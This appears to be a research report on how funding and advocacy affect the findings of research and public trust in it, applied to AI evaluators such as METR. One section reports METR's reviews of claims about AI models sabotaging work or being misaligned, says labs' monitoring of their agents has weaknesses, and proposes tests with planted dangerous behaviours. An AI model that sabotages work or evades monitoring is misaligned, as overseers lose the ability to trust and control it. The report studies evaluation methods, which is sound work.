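| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results favour the product on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
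| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the estimate for harms is too imprecise to be useful. More surprisingly, company-funded studies were better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and researchers who is getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how studies assigned patients to treatments, how well they kept track of patients, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. A reader who checked only these standard signs of quality would have no reason to trust the company-funded studies less.

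Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 influential trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that only industry paid for and in 80% of those that also had other funders.

These comparisons can mislead because companies may choose to pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect to work, in which case their trials would look better even if nobody did anything wrong. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with this problem by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs, using a sample that covered 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of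 the three trials with other funders.

Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when it faced the same competitors in trials without its maker. Oostrom also found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker competitors. Simpler comparisons mix the effects of these choices with the effect of the money, but the 49% figure excludes them. It still depends on the assumption that trials of the same drugs are otherwise equally fair, but it is the nearest thing here to evidence that funding causes the difference.

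The gap can be much wider when researchers interpret a body of evidence instead of running a trial. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. According to a BMJ news report, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking was harmless, while only 10 of the other 75 reached the same conclusion.

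Barnes and Bero reported this as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds that a review with industry ties would find no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5. For the other reviews they were 10 to 65, or about 0.15. The ratio of these odds is about 94, or 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for the reviews' quality, topic, year and peer review. But the reviews with industry ties were only about seven times as likely to find no harm (94% against 13%). Odds ratios exaggerate differences when the outcome is common.

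Some AI evaluations are more like these reviews than like drug trials. An evaluator who judges a company's whole argument that its models are safe has to weigh many kinds of evidence, which leaves more room for bias to affect the verdict. But the tobacco figures don't measure how much the money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous. Donors to AI safety could select evaluators in the same way.

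### How funding shapes findings without fraud

The simplest way for a funder to influence research is to choose the question. Fabbri and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, reviewed 36 studies and concluded that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell, sometimes at the expense of questions that matter more for public health. An earlier study by Fabbri's group, summarised in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, looked at research projects sponsored by food companies. About 40% were about physical activity and 10% about highly processed food. Even if all the exercise studies were accurate, someone who read them would come away thinking more about exercise than about food. Donors with a cause can steer attention just as easily by paying for tests of some dangers and not others.

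Researchers also choose what to compare a product with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, with another of the sponsor's drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. None of these comparisons can show that a competitor's drug is better. An AI evaluator has a similar choice when testing whether a model helps novices carry out a dangerous task. The model will look more dangerous if the comparison group has no help than if that group can use a search engine.

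Outsiders often can't tell how far the sponsor influenced such choices. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials comparing cholesterol-lowering statins with each other or with other drugs. Of the 95 trials that disclosed industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. One of these reported that the sponsor had no part in the design or analysis, and the other 19 described help such as supplying the drug, analysing the data or writing the paper.

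Selective publication explains most of the effect Oostrom measured. Trials were more likely to reach a journal if they made the sponsor's drug look good, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other rules and habits changed in the same period, but registered trials also showed a smaller effect than unregistered ones. An AI evaluator could create a similar bias by testing for ten dangers and publishing only the three tests that found something.

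Finally, authors can draw conclusions that are stronger than their data. One sign of this is that results and conclusions agree less often in company-funded studies. Scientific American's *Many Antidepressant Studies Found Tainted by Pharma Company Influence* reported that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, were 22 times less likely to include negative statements about the drug when they had authors employed by the industry. Almost half of the meta-analyses without such authors included caveats.

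Sound methods within a single study don't remove any of these biases. Researchers can randomise and blind a trial properly and still compare the drug with the wrong alternative, or never publish the result. Advance registration makes it harder to hide a study, and open data lets readers spot an overstated conclusion. A poor choice of comparison is harder to fix, because readers have to know the subject well enough to notice it. The choice of question is the hardest to correct, because checking a study can't supply the results of a test that nobody ran. Once Oostrom held the drugs constant, there was no sign that sponsors had designed their trials differently in ways the data could reveal. So for drugs, at least, the choices made before and after a trial seem to matter more than how researchers carry it out.

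### Donors with a cause and no product

Neither the 49% nor the 1.27 can be applied directly to AI evaluators, because neither figure measures the effect of a philanthropist's money. The Cochrane review compares industry-funded studies with all others, so charities and foundations are in the control group along with governments and universities. If charity-funded studies had a bias of their own, this design would hide it. Oostrom left academic and government incentives aside because they are harder to tie to a particular drug. The same difficulty arises with a donor who wants AI regulation, since no single test result is worth a known sum to that donor.

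The best-known attempt to describe bias in a good cause is *White hat bias* (2010), by Mark Cope and David Allison. They use the term for misrepresenting evidence to advance a cause that people may see as righteous. Their main example concerned two trials on sugary drinks and body weight. Each trial had some statistically significant results and some that were not significant, so later authors could choose which to mention. Cope and Allison checked how those authors described the trials. Lusk, in *Do Scientists Mislead?*, quotes their figures:

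| How later papers described the trial | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated the evidence that cutting sugary drinks helps | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Understated it | 3.5% | 0% |
| Described the findings accurately and completely | 12.7% | 33% |

Random carelessness would produce errors in both directions, so these figures are decent evidence that many nutrition researchers leaned the same way. But the figures only cover how scientists cite other people's work, and Cope and Allison did not connect the errors to who had paid the scientists. The closest parallel in AI is an advocacy group that repeats an evaluator's warning without its caveats, which could happen even if the evaluator's original report was fair.

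Cope and Allison acknowledged financial ties to food companies, as Henry Herrera, the head of a research and policy centre, pointed out in FoodNavigator's *Distortion in obesity research* (2009), a collection of readers' letters. Herrera accused them of "gray hat bias", meaning deliberate ambiguity that is as unfair as the bias they described. Their ties are a good reason to ask why they chose those two trials, but the ties don't make the percentages wrong. Anyone can look up the citing papers and count again, but outsiders can't repeat an AI evaluation that rests on confidential evidence.

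*Are All Conflicts Alike?* also used sugary drinks to test whether independent scientists or industry-funded ones were more biased. The researchers collected 133 articles published from 2001 to 2013, as scientists moved from uncertainty to broad agreement that the drinks harm health. Two raters who couldn't see the authors or funders judged how strongly each article concluded that the drinks were harmful. Of the 14 articles with industry ties, 13 found weak evidence of harm or none, compared with 22 of the 119 independent articles. Because the later consensus agreed with the independent articles, the researchers inferred that industry bias had been the bigger problem.

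That inference is reasonable but could be wrong. The consensus rested partly on the independent articles, so it isn't a neutral standard, and one of the raters had co-written an early trial on the subject. The researchers accepted that some of the independent articles might have been biased too. The method also can't be repeated for AI yet, because experts don't have a comparable consensus on how dangerous the technology is.

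Health researchers still disagree about how much weight to give such biases. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide to reviewing evidence on how companies affect health, calls white hat bias "considerably over-stated" and says that industry has often used the idea to portray expertise as bias. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research*, by contrast, argues that scientists ignore bias when no company is involved.

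Two papers in medical ethics disagree about whether non-financial interests should count as conflicts. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Non-Financial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that they should not, because everyone has beliefs, experience and intellectual commitments and can't give them up the way a researcher can turn down a payment. If every belief counts as a conflict, they argue, the term stops being useful and people focus less on money, where the evidence of bias is strongest. They would handle strong beliefs in other ways, such as including people with different views.

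Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2018), in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that financial and non-financial conflicts are not meaningfully distinct in concept and are often entangled. A researcher who wants to be proved right may also win grants and promotion if that happens. Wiersma and colleagues think there is little evidence about non-financial conflicts because few people have studied them, so the shortage does not show that these conflicts are harmless.

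Bero and Grundy are more persuasive about remedies, because an evaluator can replace a donor but not its staff's sincere belief that AI is dangerous. But when the donor chose the evaluator because of that belief, the influence of the money is hard to separate from the influence of the belief, which makes Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth more persuasive about causes. Even under Bero and Grundy's distinction between financial and non-financial interests, an evaluator would have to manage its interest in the next grant, which is financial whatever the donor wants.

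*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) suggests that belief can bias results even when no money is at stake, in which case a new funder would solve only part of the problem. Borjas and Breznau reanalysed an experiment in which 71 teams of social scientists used the same data to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had first stated their views on immigration policy. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find a more positive effect on support than teams that opposed it. The gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates, and Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of it to five decisions about how to set up the analysis.

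The finding has not held up well. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reported that a coding error had in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl also ran 84 versions of the analysis, and only the version that Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants produced a significant effect in the expected direction. Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, and say that they had acknowledged the limits of a small sample.

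The critics have the stronger case. Borjas and Breznau themselves report that the raw differences between the groups were small, and that a clear effect appeared only after they adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines. But nobody disputes that competent teams with identical data reached results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Researchers evidently have enough freedom in their methods to reach the answer they want, even if this experiment doesn't show that they used it that way.

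Nobody has a figure comparable to Oostrom's for donors with a cause. These donors can choose questions and grantees as easily as a drug company can, so some bias towards alarm is plausible, but the drug studies don't indicate how large it would be.

### What METR's findings show

METR's defenders can point out that it has published findings that would not have suited a donor who wanted alarming results. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR found that 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, though they had expected the tools to speed them up. This result would be of little use to a campaign that warns of rapid progress in AI.

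METR has also repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, while criticising Anthropic's reasons for saying so:

| Date of METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Low risk that its models would sabotage work | METR agreed, with a list of disagreements |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | METR agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
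| May 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from models automating research | METR agreed, but thought the report did not adequately support the claim |
| October 2026 | Low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models | METR agreed as a best guess, but found the report far from adequate |

In the October 2026 review, METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

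This record is evidence against the crudest accusations, which are that the evaluator always serves the campaign for regulation or always serves Anthropic. In the first case it would have disputed Anthropic's conclusions, and in the second it would have praised Anthropic's reports. METR staff also found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. That is hard to reconcile with simple leniency, although finding weaknesses was the purpose of those exercises.

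A subtler bias could still produce the same record. Agreeing that the risk is low lets METR avoid a serious clash with a company whose models it needs to use, while finding the company's arguments inadequate strengthens the case for more outside evaluation, which is METR's own work. There is no evidence that METR reasons this way, and an honest evaluator could easily have reached all four verdicts, so the verdicts alone can't show whether METR is biased.

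A few unwelcome findings are weak evidence that funding has no influence. In the drug trials, Effexor failed to beat Prozac in two of the 14 that Wyeth funded alone. Someone who knew only about those two might have concluded that Wyeth's money made no difference. Funding can affect how often researchers reach a conclusion, so a biased evaluator will still publish some results that its funders dislike. An alarming report is equally weak evidence of bias, because the system it describes may really be dangerous.

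There are also too few assessments to detect an effect of funding. Suppose that evaluators without a shared funder reach alarming conclusions half the time, and that a shared funder raises this to 63.5%, an effect as large as the one in the Cochrane review. By the standard calculation, researchers would need about 200 independent assessments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR's four reviews all concern one company and build on one another, so they aren't independent.

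Comparing METR's work before and after a change in its funding wouldn't help much either. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If its reports became more alarming after that, the reason might be the new money or the more capable models it was testing.

### A study that could detect bias

A better approach would follow Oostrom in holding the subject constant. Several evaluators would assess the same version of an AI system, with the same access, computing budget and deadline. Some would share funders with advocacy groups, while others would depend on AI companies, governments, or donors with no stake in AI policy. If their conclusions differed consistently by funder across many systems, the systems could not be the cause.

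The evaluators should work in two stages. They would first choose their own tests, which would show whether evaluators with different funding choose different questions and comparisons. Then they would all interpret one shared set of results, as the teams in the immigration experiment did with their data. If findings differed by funding only in the first stage, that would point to the choice of tests, while a difference in the second would point to how evaluators set thresholds and word their conclusions. They would need to register their plans beforehand and publish every result. Raters who didn't know who had written or funded each report could then score how alarming it was.

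If the groups' findings differed, it would still be unclear which group was wrong, because evaluators with safety-minded donors might report more danger either by exaggerating it or by being better at finding it. To separate these explanations, the organisers could include some systems in which they had secretly planted a dangerous behaviour and others that they had trained to be harmless in the same respect. Evaluators who exaggerated would raise false alarms about the harmless systems, while more skilled evaluators would detect more of the planted behaviours without raising false alarms.

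Even this study would not fully separate money from belief, since donors choose evaluators whose outlook they like. The organisers could ask staff about their views on AI risk before the work began and compare evaluators with similar views but different funders. Assigning the funding at random would be stronger still, as economists did in the Indian state of Gujarat when they changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid. Few donors would let a lottery decide which evaluator they support. But they might accept one for a single round of tests if each evaluator learned before starting which donor was paying for that round and might pay for the next.

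## Do people trust findings less when the funder or the researcher takes sides?

Readers may distrust an evaluator because of who pays it, even if the money has no effect on its findings. In experiments, people tend to trust research less when a company with a stake in the result takes part. Advocacy has less predictable effects. Scientists who argue for a policy often lose little or no credibility, but Trump supporters trusted the journal *Nature* much less after learning that it had endorsed Joe Biden. None of the experiments described here concerns AI, and none tests the effect of sharing a funder with advocates, so we need to work out why their results differ before applying them to evaluators.

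### Company money

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues asked 503 specialists in internal medicine to judge summaries of clinical trials of three fictional drugs, and 269 took part. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor, through features such as size, blinding and dropout rate. They also varied the funding statement, which named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody.

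According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, the doctors had more confidence in the more rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs. But they had less confidence in company-funded trials, were less willing to prescribe those drugs, and even rated the trials as less rigorous. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials. The funder listed on each trial was chosen at random, so real differences in quality can't explain the effect of funding.

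The experiment may overstate how much a funder's name matters to an ordinary reader. The doctors knew that the trials were fictional and that the researchers were studying the role of funding, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out. The company-funded version also gave the lead author financial ties, so the doctors may have been reacting to those ties as well as to the source of the grant. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on confidence in a study's conclusions.

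Given the funding effect described in the previous section, the doctors had good reason to trust company-funded trials less, but they were wrong to rate those trials as less rigorous when the methods were identical. Someone who distrusts an AI evaluator's donors could make the same mistake and dismiss a well-designed test, when the real worry is which tests the evaluator chose to run or publish.

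Adding respected partners to a study can restore some of the trust lost when a company is involved. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked 526 Americans to judge a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats are harmful. Each person read about one of 15 combinations drawn from four possible partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a nonprofit that campaigns on science and environmental policy. The researchers combined answers to seven questions, such as whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings, into a fairness score from 1 to 7.

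| Other partners | Fairness without Kellogg's | Fairness with Kellogg's |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.64 |
| Purdue | 5.17 | 4.23 |
| CDC | 4.91 | 4.17 |
| UCS | 5.42 | 4.18 |
| Purdue and CDC | 4.86 | 4.23 |
| Purdue and UCS | 5.48 | 4.82 |
| CDC and UCS | 5.44 | 4.26 |
| All three | 5.29 | 4.56 |

Every combination with Kellogg's scored lower than every combination without it. Adding the other three partners to Kellogg's closed a little over half of the gap between the score for Kellogg's alone and the score for those three without Kellogg's. Each combination had only 26 to 44 readers, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. On average, Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.92 points, while Purdue and the CDC had no statistically significant effect. Besley and colleagues repeated the experiment with 627 people, using a study of genetically modified grain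 and a different government agency, and Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.73 points.

People who thought a partnership was fair were also more willing to use its results. In a third experiment, 222 people described the partnership's strengths and weaknesses in their own words. Of those who read about a version that included Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problematic partner, and 30% thought the other partners might keep it in check. An evaluator that takes money from an AI company therefore shouldn't expect a few university or government partners to remove all suspicion.

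Adding UCS, a campaigning group, raised the fairness score by 0.41 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, which is a more surprising result. There are reasons to doubt that evaluators with ties to advocates would benefit in the same way. Besley and colleagues had picked organisations that students viewed favourably, and some readers may have taken UCS for a purely scientific body. One of the seven questions was about whether the partners would slant their research to favour industry, but none was about whether they would slant it against industry, so the score was better suited to detecting suspicion of companies than of campaigners.

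### Scientists who argue for a policy

In 2014, Kotcher and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on advocacy, published in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed 1,235 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. The six versions of the post ranged from reporting recent evidence about the climate to calling for a specific policy, either limiting emissions from coal-fired power plants or building more nuclear plants.

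Readers found Wilson about as credible when he argued for limits on coal as when he described new evidence, according to a co-author's account in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reported that the loss was slight. In The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*, Kotcher concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to engage in some forms of advocacy.

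Wilson's advocacy was very mild, though. Readers saw only a short post about an interview and rated all six versions as more scientific than political. Kotcher and colleagues didn't test partisan statements, rallies or opinion articles. Eos also noted that people might react differently if an institution took the position, which is the case that matters for an evaluator. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that the climate scientist Simon Donner, in a commentary on the study, warned that the study was not a "green light" for scientists to say anything they liked.

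The exception for nuclear power suggests that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) examined this with 2,453 American adults on four topics: flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. A scientist either gave only information or also recommended a controversial or uncontroversial solution. The researchers later found errors in their data and published new figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019). In those figures, a controversial recommendation lowered the scientist's credibility on flu (a coefficient of −0.38) and raised it on severe weather (0.26), with no clear effect on the other two topics. Credibility depended a lot on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

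Newer experiments also disagree. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 people in the Netherlands an article about replacing garden tiles with plants (*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*). Some read a neutral version, and others one in which the scientist urged everyone to get rid of their tiles. On average, those who read the advocacy version found the scientist more credible. Few people have strong political feelings about garden tiles, so these conditions were close to the most favorable for advocacy.

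Van Sebille and colleagues measured credibility as an average of competence, integrity and goodwill, and the advocate's score rose specifically because of higher ratings for sensitivity and care for society. They also describe a 2021 study by Cologna and colleagues in which advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem more concerned with society's interests and no less honest, but less objective. An evaluator's usefulness depends on its objectivity, so advocacy could raise its score on a general measure of credibility and still make it less useful.

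Protest is a stronger form of advocacy. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, asked 2,856 Americans to read about a climate protest, which was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others the scientist joined it. Participants found the scientist no less credible for joining than for endorsing. But as Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, no version described a scientist who neither endorsed nor joined the protest. The experiment therefore can't show whether endorsing a protest makes a scientist less credible.

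Thürmer and colleagues did include scientists who weren't activists. In their first experiment, 491 Americans considered a climate activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive, than a scientist who gave public lectures and spoke to the media. In the second, 636 Americans considered a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience less competent and more hypocritical than one who only taught and did research. They also trusted the protester's field less.

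Thürmer and colleagues' result may differ from Dablander's partly because they showed each reader both scientists, which made the contrast hard to miss. Readers in Dablander's experiment saw only one version. The activist in Thürmer's first experiment also wrote that there was no strong divide between their research and their activism. Evaluators usually say that they do keep the two separate, so the experiment may exaggerate how much trust an evaluator would lose by supporting a policy.

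### When a journal endorses a candidate

Trust fell much more when a scientific journal took sides in an election. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read about *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden in the 2020 election, including its criticism of how Trump handled the pandemic. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred Biden or Trump.

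| What Zhang measured | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A change of 0.85 is very large for a single short message, and more than five times the effect that Thürmer and colleagues used to plan their second experiment. Reading about the endorsement also changed what people did. Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. Of the Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement, 37.1% asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about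 23% of those who had. The endorsement had no clear effect on what either side thought of the candidates.

Trump supporters who hadn't expected an endorsement lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. Zhang takes this as a sign that people learned something new about the journal and weren't just reacting to a reminder of politics. If the same applies to donors, an evaluator may lose more trust when a critic reveals a tie than when readers already knew about it.

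Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed Zhang's data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and confirmed the fall in trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general had fallen too. Zhang cautions that such a spillover may occur only with very prominent journals, which people treat as representatives of science. METR is the AI evaluator most likely to have that role, so a political stand by METR could reduce trust in other evaluators even if they were not involved.

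Zhang questioned people only once, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasted. It also can't show whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust by criticising Trump's record without endorsing Biden. This second limitation matters for evaluators because they are more likely to criticise a government's AI policy than to tell people how to vote.

### Why advocacy sometimes costs trust

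Zhang uses Donner's scale of advocacy to explain the difference from Kotcher's result. Statements near the bottom report facts, those higher up recommend policies, and those close to the top urge political tactics, such as voting for a particular candidate. The higher a scientist goes, the greater the risk of alienating people with different politics. The scale explains why Wilson's posts and *Nature*'s endorsement had different effects, but not why Wilson lost credibility over nuclear power and not over coal. Both posts recommended specific policies, so readers' opinions of those policies must have mattered too.

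Political identity affects trust even without advocacy. Conservatives in Kotcher's experiment found Wilson less credible whichever post they read. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. So when conservatives distrust an AI evaluator, its donors may not be the cause, and replacing the donors might not restore trust.

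People's response to a message can depend on who delivers it. *Endorsements vs. information* describes an October 2020 experiment in which Trump's endorsement of the coming COVID vaccine reduced people's intention to get it by about 9 percentage points and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a government infectious disease expert, raised it by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. The experiment measured intentions, not trust, but it shows that an expert without a party label could persuade people in both parties, even on a subject as political as the vaccine. An evaluator could lose a similar advantage if people start to associate it with a party.

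In the advocacy experiments, people judged a scientist or journal that had itself taken a position. An evaluator that shares a donor with a campaign is linked to advocacy less directly. To distrust it because of that donor, a reader has to believe that the donor wants alarming findings and that this affects the evaluator's work. Some readers won't make that connection, which is a reason to expect a smaller loss of trust. Others may see the evaluator as a hidden part of the campaign and trust it less than an organisation that campaigns openly.

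The company experiments don't settle this either. In Kesselheim's experiment, doctors judged research whose funder stayed in the background, but that funder was a drug company, which profits directly from a good result. In Besley's experiments, the campaigning group took part in the research. A philanthropist who supports AI regulation pays for the work, as the drug company does, and wants a particular policy, as the campaigning group does. Readers could react to either similarity.

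### The missing experiment

An experiment on shared funders would change only the statement about the evaluator's money and activities. Researchers could write a short report on tests of a fictional AI model, keep the description of the methods identical, and attach one of these statements at random:

| Statement in the report | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A foundation with no other work on AI paid for the tests | The level of trust without a relevant tie |
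| A foundation that also funds a campaign for AI regulation paid for them | The effect of a shared funder |
| A foundation with no other work on AI paid, but the evaluator itself campaigns for regulation | The effect of the evaluator's own advocacy |
| The company that built the model paid for them | The effect of company money |

Half of the readers would see results suggesting the model was dangerous, and half would see reassuring results. Each group should contain equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The statements shouldn't mention a party, because Zhang's result suggests that a party label could far outweigh the effect of the donor's position on AI. Readers should rate the evaluator's competence and honesty, and also say whether they think the report exaggerates or understates the danger, which would separate suspicion of campaigners from suspicion of companies. They could then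 choose whose report on another model to read, much as Zhang let people choose among sources on vaccines.

The experiment would need about 700 readers per statement to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest loss of trust (a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two statements). Testing four statements, with separate results for each party, would take about 5,600 people, somewhat more than Zhang recruited. Detecting an effect as large as the one on Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge would take only about 22 readers per statement, so a smaller version would be feasible with legislative staff and government officials, who are more likely than the general public to use an evaluation.

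One sentence about a donor isn't enough to test whether readers see an evaluator as independent, so some readers should also get a full page about the donor's other grants, its role in choosing the evaluator's projects, and any firewall between donor and evaluator. If trust fell after the sentence but recovered after the full page, the evaluator would mainly need to explain its relationship with the donor better. If trust stayed low among readers of both parties, for both reassuring and alarming results, the evaluator would have a much stronger reason to find another donor.

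## Does disclosing a conflict of interest repair trust?

Disclosing a conflict of interest rarely makes people trust the person who has it, and in some experiments it has made that person's advice worse. It works better as a deterrent, because people who know they will have to disclose a conflict often avoid it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is nevertheless part of virtually every conflict-of-interest policy.

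Disclosure is meant to discourage conflicts of interest and to let readers give conflicted findings less weight. The second is hard to do. Daylian Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, sets out three conditions for it to work: readers must be able to estimate how much the conflict has influenced the source, they must be able to correct for that influence, and they must correct any harm the disclosure itself does. Readers who learn that an evaluator's donor also funds a campaign for AI regulation will struggle with the first condition, because they can guess which way the findings might lean but not how far.

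### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) published the dissertation's best-known experiment under the same title. They asked 147 students to play a guessing game with six jars of coins, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and guessed its value. The others, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators written suggestions.

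Estimators earned $5 for guessing the value of the money in a jar to within 50 cents, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. Some advisers were paid on the same terms. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. For a jar that held $15.58, a guess of $16 would earn the estimator $5 and a conflicted adviser nothing, while a guess of $21 would earn the estimator nothing and the adviser $5.50.

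For about half of the conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, disclosing that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed. Every adviser wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could tell how much the advisers exaggerated.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
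|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between guess and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made the advice worse, raising the average suggestion by $4. Estimators who read the disclosure moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than those who hadn't. Their average error was 30% larger, and they earned 21% less.

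Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers behaved this way, and examined both further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). An adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate (strategic exaggeration). An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing).

The result for estimators is less certain than the result for advisers. The fall in estimators' pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students also tended to undervalue the jars even when nobody had a conflict. Inflated advice therefore sometimes moved their estimates closer to the true value by accident, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further off.

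A second experiment that Cain describes addressed this problem by asking about something people could judge better. In it, 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of about $236,000 when they kept the conflict secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. This time, disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly, which tended to improve their guesses, but the overall effect on pay was similar to that in the first experiment.

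People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, even when they know its source is unreliable. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that whoever suggested the number wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers still followed the suggested numbers, and the warnings had no significant effect. If an evaluator reports that a model succeeded at 83% of dangerous tasks, readers may remember the 83% whatever they learn about the evaluator's donors.

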